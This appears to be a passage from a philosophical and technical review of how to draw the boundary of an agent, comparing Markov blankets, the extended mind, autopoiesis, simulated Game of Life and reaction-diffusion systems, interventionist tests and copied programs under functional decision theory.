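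*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses these frames because they separate the agent from its environment, as dualistic models do, but keep the agent part of the world. The lamp example also shows that the choice of frame may depend on facts about the person's situation. The first frame suits someone downstairs who can't see the lamp or the other switch, while the second suits someone who can watch the lamp and flip the switch whenever the light is wrong.

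### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have argued about a movable border of this kind since 1998, when Andy Clark and David Chalmers published *The Extended Mind*. They imagined Otto, a man with a failing memory who always carries a notebook of useful facts, such as the address of a museum. They argued that the entries are among Otto's beliefs. The claim covers only standing beliefs, which a person has even when not thinking about them. For example, most Americans believe that Missouri is a state, though they rarely think about it. Otto has to look up the address before he can use it, just as other people have to recall it.

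The philosopher Jakob Hohwy draws the border at the senses instead. He thinks the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the errors. The sensory input and the brain's output to the body form a Markov blanket, so the mind begins at the receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord. On this view, illusions are possible because the brain can't distinguish two causes that stimulate the senses in exactly the same way. The view also places the notebook outside the mind.

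Clark's *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* replies to several of Hohwy's objections, including his doubt that a notebook plays any part in reducing prediction errors. Clark argues that something can be part of a system without working the way the rest of it does. Some birds, for example, swallow stones that sit in the gizzard and help grind up food. The stones are inert, but they help keep the bird alive. Clark also imagines aliens whose brains store some memories as fixed images, which they have to interpret afresh each time, much as we do with a photograph. We would count those images as part of the aliens' minds, so a notebook's inertness is not a good reason to exclude it from its user's mind.

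Hohwy also asks which larger system reduces errors about causes outside itself once the notebook is included. Clark proposes the person together with the notebook, because an address in it refers to a place outside both. He compares this pair to a spider with its web. Finally, Hohwy worries that the notebook would be both part of the mind and an object the mind perceives, which would give us two overlapping agents. Clark points out that spectacles are part of how people see while wearing them, but become an object to look for when lost.

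Clark draws a more general lesson from caterpillars. A caterpillar and the butterfly it turns into have different bodies, eat different food and move in different ways, so no single blanket lasts through the animal's life. He suggests identifying a persisting agent with the process that keeps rebuilding its own borders. At any moment there are also blankets within blankets, from the parts of a cell up to the whole body and beyond. In his view none of them is privileged, and which one we emphasise depends on what we want to explain.

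An experiment he discusses shows why blankets alone can't settle the dispute. Researchers found that people read sentences about emotions more slowly after Botox had stiffened their faces. We might wonder whether the moving face is part of the process of understanding those sentences or just gives the brain another input. Asking whether the face lies inside the mind's blanket only restates the question.

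Clark's argument about whether blankets favour Hohwy's border is the stronger one. But if the right border depends on our purposes, Hohwy isn't wrong either, since his border suits the study of what a brain can find out, while Clark's suits explaining why Otto turns up at the museum. If someone changed the address in Otto's notebook, he would go to the wrong place, just as another person would if their memory were altered. Changing a street sign might also send him to the wrong place, though hardly anyone would count the sign as part of Otto. The notebook differs from the sign in degree, because it goes wherever he goes and affects what he does on many different errands. The visible trail that helped Martin and colleagues' programs find their goal falls somewhere between the notebook and the sign.

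### Some cuts work better than others

People who hold that the border depends on the describer usually argue that it still isn't arbitrary, because some borders allow much better or shorter predictions than others. On an otherwise empty grid, we can predict everything a glider will do from its position and which of its 16 states it is in. If we draw the border down the middle of the glider, we can't predict even the next state of the left half without information about the right half. A border that includes an extra patch of empty grid allows equally good predictions as one around the glider, but makes the description longer.

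This reply eliminates most of the absurd borders but leaves several reasonable ones. Suppose two gliders travel side by side and never meet anything. We can describe them more briefly as one object, because we need to give their shape and direction only once. But to predict what happens when something hits one of them, we do better to treat them separately. The shortest description therefore depends on which events we want it to cover.

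The position also isn't circular, even though describers are agents too. Agents exist only relative to a description, but a description can be accurate even if nobody ever gives it, so the first describer didn't need anyone to describe it. Bacteria swam towards food long before anyone could say so, and "it swims towards food" would have predicted their movements better than "it drifts at random". We need a describer to choose a purpose, but one description can be more successful than another without one.

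Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, think this still gives the observer too large a role. They distinguish an observer's coarse-graining from one that the system produces itself. The molecules in a cell's signalling network can combine in an astronomical number of ways, but the cell's reactions depend on only some of the differences between these combinations. The bacterium *E. coli* treats warmth as a sign that oxygen is about to run out and turns down its genes for respiration in advance. When warmth no longer precedes a loss of oxygen, bacteria can evolve to weaken this response. Horibe and Suzuki regard work on interpretation maps as mainly descriptive, because it starts with a system that already regulates itself successfully and doesn't explain how such a system arises.

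Horibe and Suzuki are right that the differences a cell responds to don't depend on us. But a kitchen scale responds to weight and ignores colour, so responding to only some differences isn't enough for agency. They therefore also require the coarse variables to constrain the small parts that produce them, in a loop that helps the system regulate itself. This requirement brings their account close to autopoiesis and closure of constraints.

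### The most efficient border

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, treats the choice of border as an optimisation problem. The proposal is part of a speculative preprint that also tries to derive gravity from limits on information processing, but we can assess it separately. Fagan defines a system's intelligence as

$$\chi=\frac{W_{\text{causal}}}{I_{\text{irr}}}$$

The numerator is the work towards a goal that the system brings about in its surroundings, beyond what would have happened if the system had been passive. An avalanche that passes a rock therefore adds nothing to the rock's numerator. The denominator is the amount of information that the system irreversibly processes. By Landauer's principle, this processing gives off heat, at least $3\times10^{-21}$ joules for each bit erased at room temperature.

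To find an agent, Fagan simultaneously chooses a border and a coarse-graining of what is inside it. The surroundings may influence the inside only through the border. The description has to keep the distinctions the system needs for its work and no others. Suppose a thermostat needs one bit a minute to tell whether the room is too cold. If we include a part that also records whether the television is on, the system has to erase two bits a minute to achieve the same heating, so $\chi$ falls by half. If we describe the input too coarsely to tell a cold room from a warm one, we lose the distinction on which the useful heating depends.

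The measure seems to favour small agents. Someone who turns on an electric heater may process an enormous amount of information first, whereas the switch only has to change between two positions. If we draw the border around the switch, the same work is divided by far less information, so the switch could score much higher than the person. Fagan also wants the border to maximise a second ratio, the work towards a goal per unit of information that the system preserves internally, which he calls consciousness in a purely operational sense. The same border may not maximise both ratios.

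If one border did best on both, that would make it a fact about the world in one sense. Once we have fixed the goal, the period and the list of possible borders, anyone with the same measurements should find the same best border. But nothing in physics requires us to prefer $\chi$ to some other measure. Fagan calls identifying the system a modelling decision, and the goals he uses come from outside the theory. If the goal changes from keeping the room warm to keeping the fuel bill low, the best border may move even though nothing in the house has changed.

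## How the positions judge the same cases, and where they part

If the best border depends on a goal that someone has chosen, some of the proposals may conflict only because they serve different goals. Applying them all to the same seven cases helps to separate these conflicts from ones that evidence could settle. There are eight criteria to apply:

- **screen**: a Markov blanket with an active part that carries influence outward
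- **upkeep**: low leakage, with decisions that keep the boundary working
- **pattern**: parts in space and time that all make one another more probable
- **closure**: processes that produce one another and their own border and, for agency, regulate the system's exchanges with its surroundings
- **scrambling**: survival that suffers when the system loses its information about its surroundings
- **carry-over**: information that the system carries into its own next state
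- **adaptation**: behaviour that would change if its effects changed
- **frames**: agency relative to a description, which may be more or less useful

In the table, plain type marks verdicts that supporters of a position have stated, and italics mark inferences from their definitions. Biehl left goals undefined, so the pattern column records only whether something is a single entity. The last four columns mostly show no border, because those criteria either require somebody to have drawn one already or let the describer choose it.

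| | Screen | Upkeep | Pattern | Closure | Scrambling | Carry-over | Adaptation | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | *yes: outer grains* | *no* | *one entity* | no | no | *high* | no | little use |
| candle flame | *yes: edge of the burning zone* | *perhaps: edge of the hot gas* | *one entity* | no | *no* | *some* | *no* | *little use* |
| thermostat | *yes: sensor and switch* | *no* | *one entity* | *no* | *no* | *low* | only with its designers | borderline |
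| glider | *yes: a moving ring of cells* | *yes: its outer cells* | *one entity* | makes itself: 22 cells; agency disputed | *no* | *high* | *no* | *little use* |
| bacterium | yes: membrane | *yes: membrane* | *one entity* | yes: membrane | yes | *high* | *only its lineage* | *useful* |
| termite colony with mound | *yes: several nested borders* | *yes: mound wall* | *one entity* | *yes: mound wall* | *yes* | *high* | *partly* | *useful, with several borders* |
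| person with notebook | yes: the senses, or person plus notebook | *yes: skin* | *one entity, perhaps with notebook* | *yes: body, perhaps with notebook* | *yes* | *high, higher with notebook* | yes | useful, with either border |

The bacterium qualifies as an agent under nearly every criterion, and the criteria that define a boundary place it at the membrane. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many authors had cells in mind when they wrote their definitions.

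The criteria differ most on the thermostat. It has the arrangement of influences that the blanket view requires, but it fails the tests of self-maintenance because a cold room does it no harm. Horibe and Suzuki deny agency to a similar device, the Watt governor. They find a loop in it, since the angle of its arms constrains the valve, but no compression of information. An on-off thermostat does compress information, because it responds the same way to all temperatures below its setting. To exclude it, they would have to rely on their other requirement, that a system generate its own constraints instead of getting them from a designer. They exclude large language models on that ground.

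The glider does well on closure, but so do simpler patterns in the Game of Life. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports that Beer also found the block and the blinker autopoietic. A blinker is a row of three live cells that switches between horizontal and vertical. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (2025) treats the glider as an early step towards models of whole cells.

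Nobody doubts that the case of the person with a notebook involves an agent, so the positions disagree only about where its boundary lies. In the thermostat case, they disagree mostly about whether there is an agent at all.

### Several criteria on one simulated system

Most authors test only their own criterion, but *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* applies several to one system. Each spot is a patch of one chemical that consumes another. Spots split in two as they grow, and may die when their neighbours use up the chemical they consume. On Friston's account, a spot's boundary should change slowly, have separate inward and outward channels, and screen the inside from the outside.

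The spots roughly meet the first condition, since a typical spot moves only 3% of its radius in the time the background chemistry takes to settle. They also meet the second, since food flowed in and product flowed out in all of about 96,000 observations. But this second result is almost guaranteed, because the study defines a spot as a place with a lot of product, which is also where food is scarce.

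The third condition fails. The average concentrations of product inside and just outside a spot share about 0.11 bits of information. If we know the flow of both chemicals across the boundary, the two averages share more, 0.19 bits, because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. If we instead know the concentrations at the boundary, the averages still share 0.09 bits.

A band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as the spot's radius screened the inside from what lay beyond, leaving less than 0.01 bits of shared information between them. But discs of the same size in places with no spot needed an even thinner band for the same screening. The screening therefore comes from diffusion and doesn't help us find the spots.

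The study also calculated a free energy of the kind Friston uses. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose before a spot split and fell afterwards. But it closely tracked a much simpler measure, how far a spot's profile departs from the average profile (correlation 0.93). So a free energy that behaves as the theory predicts isn't evidence that a spot infers anything.

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, compared 2,000 small worlds. Each is a ring of 210 cells, ten of which follow one rule and the other 200 another. Each cell's next state depends on its present state and those of its two neighbours. After 64 ticks, LuValle and colleagues flipped one cell and followed the consequences for another 32 ticks. They measured how widely a change inside the ten cells spread outside, how widely a change outside spread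 inside, and how much of an inside change lasted when they kept the outside on its original course. They calculated an overall *coupling* by adding the first two scores and multiplying the sum by the third.

Coupling was above zero in 1,625 of the 2,000 worlds. In 725 of these, the inside influenced the outside more than the outside influenced it, and in the other 900 it had less influence. But coupling doesn't require regulation. Rule 90, under which a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, had no task to perform, yet when every cell followed it, coupling was 0.12, more than five times the average for all 2,000 worlds.

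LuValle and colleagues also built two controllers that had to match a random bit. In each, the signal passed through a sensor that was wrong 10% of the time, an internal channel that was wrong 5% of the time, and an actuator that was wrong 10% of the time. One controller passed the signal on and the other inverted it. The three stages carried 0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits in both controllers, but the first succeeded 78.8% of the time and the second only 21.2%. The task still requires information. LuValle and colleagues prove that to achieve the first controller's error rate, every stage must carry at least about 0.25 bits. But to tell whether a controller is helping or doing harm, we need a standard of success as well as the amount of information.

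### Observation or intervention

Screens, leakage and patterns depend on the probabilities of what happens, whereas the scrambling and adaptation tests require someone to intervene. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, describes two worlds that nobody could tell apart by watching alone.

Each world is a row of cells that hold two bits each. In the first world, neither bit ever changes. In the second, the first bit of each cell stays where it is, but the second bits all move one cell to the right at every tick. Both worlds start with the same word written in the first bits at two places, and with the second bit of every cell at 0. Since moving zeros makes no difference, the two worlds have identical histories.

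Now suppose we change one of the second bits under the left-hand word to 1. In the first world the 1 stays there, but in the second it travels along the row and eventually reaches the right-hand word. One word can therefore affect the other only in the second world. Any measure that uses only the actual history must give the same result for both worlds.

We also have to measure how much information gets through, because knowing which interventions have effects isn't enough. Suppose each cell holds eight bits, and its contents move one cell to the right at every tick. In one world, all eight bits arrive. In the other, only one bit arrives, which records whether the number of 1s was odd. If the starting pattern uses only the first bit of each cell, both worlds have the same history, and interventions can have effects in the same places. But the first world preserves every change we make to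 the moving pattern, while the second reduces eight bits to one.

Doubrovinski says that Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text. That is a reason to be cautious about the longer proofs, but these two examples are short enough to check by hand.

A defender of observation can reply that both examples depend on bits that never vary. If the second bits sometimes differed from 0, an observer would soon see them moving. More generally, suppose we record every variable in a world and every possible state occurs often enough. The records then give us the probability of each next state from each present one, so we would learn nothing new by setting a state by hand.

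Interventions also have drawbacks. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) presents a method for finding which parts of a learning program's observations respond to its actions. An experimenter overrides the actions and looks for changes in the observations. This is easy in a simulation, but a physical robot needs safety precautions. The method also assumes that the causal connections stay the same during the test.

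The positions therefore disagree about systems in which some causes go unrecorded or some states never occur. Both conditions are normal outside simulations, so interventions seem necessary for most real systems. Researchers could test this in simulated worlds where interventions have already located the borders, by hiding some of the variables and giving a statistical method longer and more varied records. If the borders it finds came to match the known ones, observation would be enough for worlds of that kind.

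### Whether the border has to come first

LuValle and colleagues chose the ten inside cells before they measured anything. Critics consider such tests circular, because we need a border to measure agency but hoped to use agency to find the border. The choice of inside cells can affect the result. For one pair of rules, LuValle and colleagues measured the balance of influence on a scale from −1 (all inward) to +1 (all outward). It was −0.44 with six inside cells and +0.12 with twenty. But widening the inside also makes more cells follow the inside rule, so the two results come from different worlds and don't show the effect of moving the border within one world.

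The circularity is harmless if we can test every candidate border and most of them fail. The ring has only 43,890 unbroken stretches of cells (210 starting points times 209 lengths), so a computer could score each one without changing any cell's rule. If the original ten cells scored much better than the rest, their border would not depend on the experimenters' choice, but it would if thousands of other stretches scored equally well. LuValle and colleagues leave this kind of comparison for future work.

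The circle does more harm when every border passes, as it would in a search that allowed any goal, however contrived.

Doubrovinski avoids choosing a border by considering every region at once. A region is *autonomous* if changes inside it reach some later region in full, while changes to the cells around it hardly reach that later region. One test case is the *parity rule* on a square grid, under which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are 1. Under this rule, all regions of the same shape are equally autonomous, so none stands out. This seems right, because the rule treats all patterns the same way.

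A better test case would be a world in which some regions should stand out, but the two most obvious ways of building one fail. If the membrane around a region consists of ordinary cell states, a random change to the region will almost certainly break it. If it consists of cells that can never change or influence anything, the rule already marks the border. The membrane needs to repair itself after a disturbance. A proof that the enclosed regions in such a world are autonomous, and that no others are, would show that the test can find a border the rule doesn't already mark. Doubrovinski lists this as an open problem.

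### Agents that others keep going

Many theorists require self-repair for another reason. Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues argue in *Life as Plasmas* (2026) that information matters to a system only if the system is in danger of falling apart. They use the philosopher Mark Bickhard's contrast between a candle flame and a bacterium. The flame keeps itself burning but can't change what it does to find better conditions. The bacterium can, by tumbling and setting off in a new direction.

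Their own example is a *dusty plasma*, an electrically charged gas with grains of dust in it. The grains can form spirals that channel the flow of charge, and this flow holds the spirals together. If the flow stops, the spirals fall apart at once. A computer simulation, by contrast, can stop for years and then resume where it left off.

Hinrichs and colleagues apply the same criteria to several systems and conclude that plasmas meet every physical condition on their list, while the rolling currents in a heated fluid lack closure. A population of self-copying programs has heredity but no physical closure. They call this lack of closure a structural zero, so it seems to follow from their definition of closure and can't count as independent evidence against software. The plasma is also an awkward example because, in the laboratory, experimenters have to supply its voltage and gas flow.

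Some apparent agents depend heavily on others. A patient on a ventilator relies on a machine and the hospital staff, yet can still decide whom to see. A chess program does nothing to keep its computer running, but it adjusts its moves to its opponent's. If we reserve the word "agent" for things that maintain themselves, we will need another word for the chess program when we explain its moves.

Someone who requires self-maintenance can reply that most of the patient's body still maintains itself and that the chess program's goal came from its makers. Horibe and Suzuki would probably agree about the program, but they don't require self-maintenance to succeed. In their view, people with chronic fatigue or severe anxiety remain agents even when their attempts at regulation keep failing, so a short life doesn't rule out agency either.

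*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) measures survival and influence separately in a simulation of an agent in a ring-shaped world, switching off one feature at a time. When actions had costs and the agent couldn't repair itself, there was no state from which it could be sure of staying safe. Switching off what the paper calls the protocol left the number of safe states unchanged but substantially reduced the agent's influence, measured as empowerment. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes scoring such properties separately. It suggests that an ordinary machine may score well on skill and badly on closure, while a cell may score well on closure and survival but less well on finding new possibilities for action.

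Much of this dispute is therefore about which property something must have to be called an "agent". The rest is about whether things that maintain themselves can pursue goals in ways that other things can't. To test this, an experimenter could train two groups of programs on the same task, maintaining one group and making the other repair itself, and then reverse the effects of some actions. If both groups readjusted equally well across many such changes, self-maintenance would not be necessary for this kind of readjustment.

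### One border or one for each scale

In Tononi's theory, when candidates overlap, only the one with the most integrated information counts. The best reason for such a rule is that otherwise we seem to count causes twice. When termites mend a hole in the mound, it would be odd to say that the termites mended it and that the colony then mended it as well. But we can describe one event at two levels without counting it twice, as when we say that a striker scored a goal and that the team scored it.

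On the other side, *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes blankets within blankets, where each level keeps some autonomy while larger ones constrain and coordinate it. Doubrovinski also arrives at nested individuals and thinks this suits biology, with its cells in organisms and organisms in colonies. The drawback is that the nested structure starts from all possible regions, including ones nobody would call individuals. The test of autonomy is supposed to show which sizes matter, but it hasn't yet done so convincingly.

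The number of individuals can also change over time. Doubrovinski discusses the ship of Theseus, whose owner replaces its planks one by one while someone stores the old planks and builds a second ship from them. A change made to the ship before the work starts can affect both later ships, but a change made to a plank already in storage affects only the second. On this account, one ship has split into two, and there is no further fact about which is the original.

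The chemical spots raise the same problem in practice. A spot that narrows in the middle like a peanut may split or become round again. The study counted a split as a division only if the two new spots lasted more than 50 units of time. With a shorter threshold, it could have counted more divisions.

The disagreement would be easier to settle if someone built a world in which a small region and a larger one around it both passed the same test for the same long period, each much better than regions of intermediate size. Choosing only one as the agent would then be a convention. A proof that this can't happen, perhaps because control by the whole always weakens control by its parts, would support a single border. For now, biology seems to support several borders, since people and their gut bacteria both repair themselves.

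### Two copies of one program

All these borders enclose something in space, which makes identical programs in different places a hard case. Suppose a program runs on a computer in Oslo, and an exact copy runs with the same input in Lima. Each copy can either keep \$1 for its owner or send \$3 to the other copy's owner.

If the Oslo copy treats the Lima copy as part of its environment, it should keep the dollar, because keeping earns its owner \$1 more whatever the other copy does. But the copies always give the same output, so either both keep and each owner gets \$1, or both send and each owner gets \$3. Supporters of *functional decision theory* therefore recommend sending. They hold that an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs, so when choosing, it counts both copies as itself.

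The copies could also count as one entity because their states are correlated. Suppose the program has 1,024 equally likely states and the two copies always match. Any particular pair of matching states is then 1,024 times as probable as if the copies were independent. Dividing the pair into an Oslo part and a Lima part therefore scores 10 bits on Biehl's measure, whatever the distance between the cities, so a single entity could span both.

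Interventions again distinguish the copies, because changing the memory of the computer in Oslo does nothing to the one in Lima. The parity rule provides an exact example. A single live cell becomes four after one tick, one on each side of where it was. After two ticks there are still four, each two cells from the start. Larger patterns also produce four exact copies at certain times. The copies move apart at the greatest speed the rule allows, so a change to one never reaches another, and Doubrovinski counts them as four individuals. But a change to the original pattern before it splits will appear in all four.

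Functional decision theorists have a third change in mind. They consider what would happen if the program gave a different output for the same input, in which case both copies would give it. But the output of a fixed program is as settled as the sum of 7 and 5, so they are reasoning about something impossible. There is no generally accepted account of how to do this.

Some writers on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, locate agents in a space of computations instead of in physical space. One version treats an agent as everything it would do in different possible situations. Another includes worlds whose mathematics is inconsistent, so that the space can represent an agent's reasoning about impossible outputs. Biehl treats an animal that hops left as a different pattern from one that hops right, whereas in the first version both hops belong to one agent.

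The two copies show that one border can't serve every purpose. There are two agents if we want to know what stops when someone unplugs the computer in Oslo, but it may be better to count one if we want to know what the program should choose. It is also unclear how similar two programs must be to count as the same agent. They might have different code but always give the same answers, or share nearly all their code but disagree about one input in a million.

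Knowing a computation's position in a space of computations also isn't enough to identify the physical things running it. The machine that counted heads and tails had two consistent interpretations, so it could occupy two positions in that space at once. To find the agent in Oslo, we would still have to decide which parts of the computer, and which of their changes, belong to the program.
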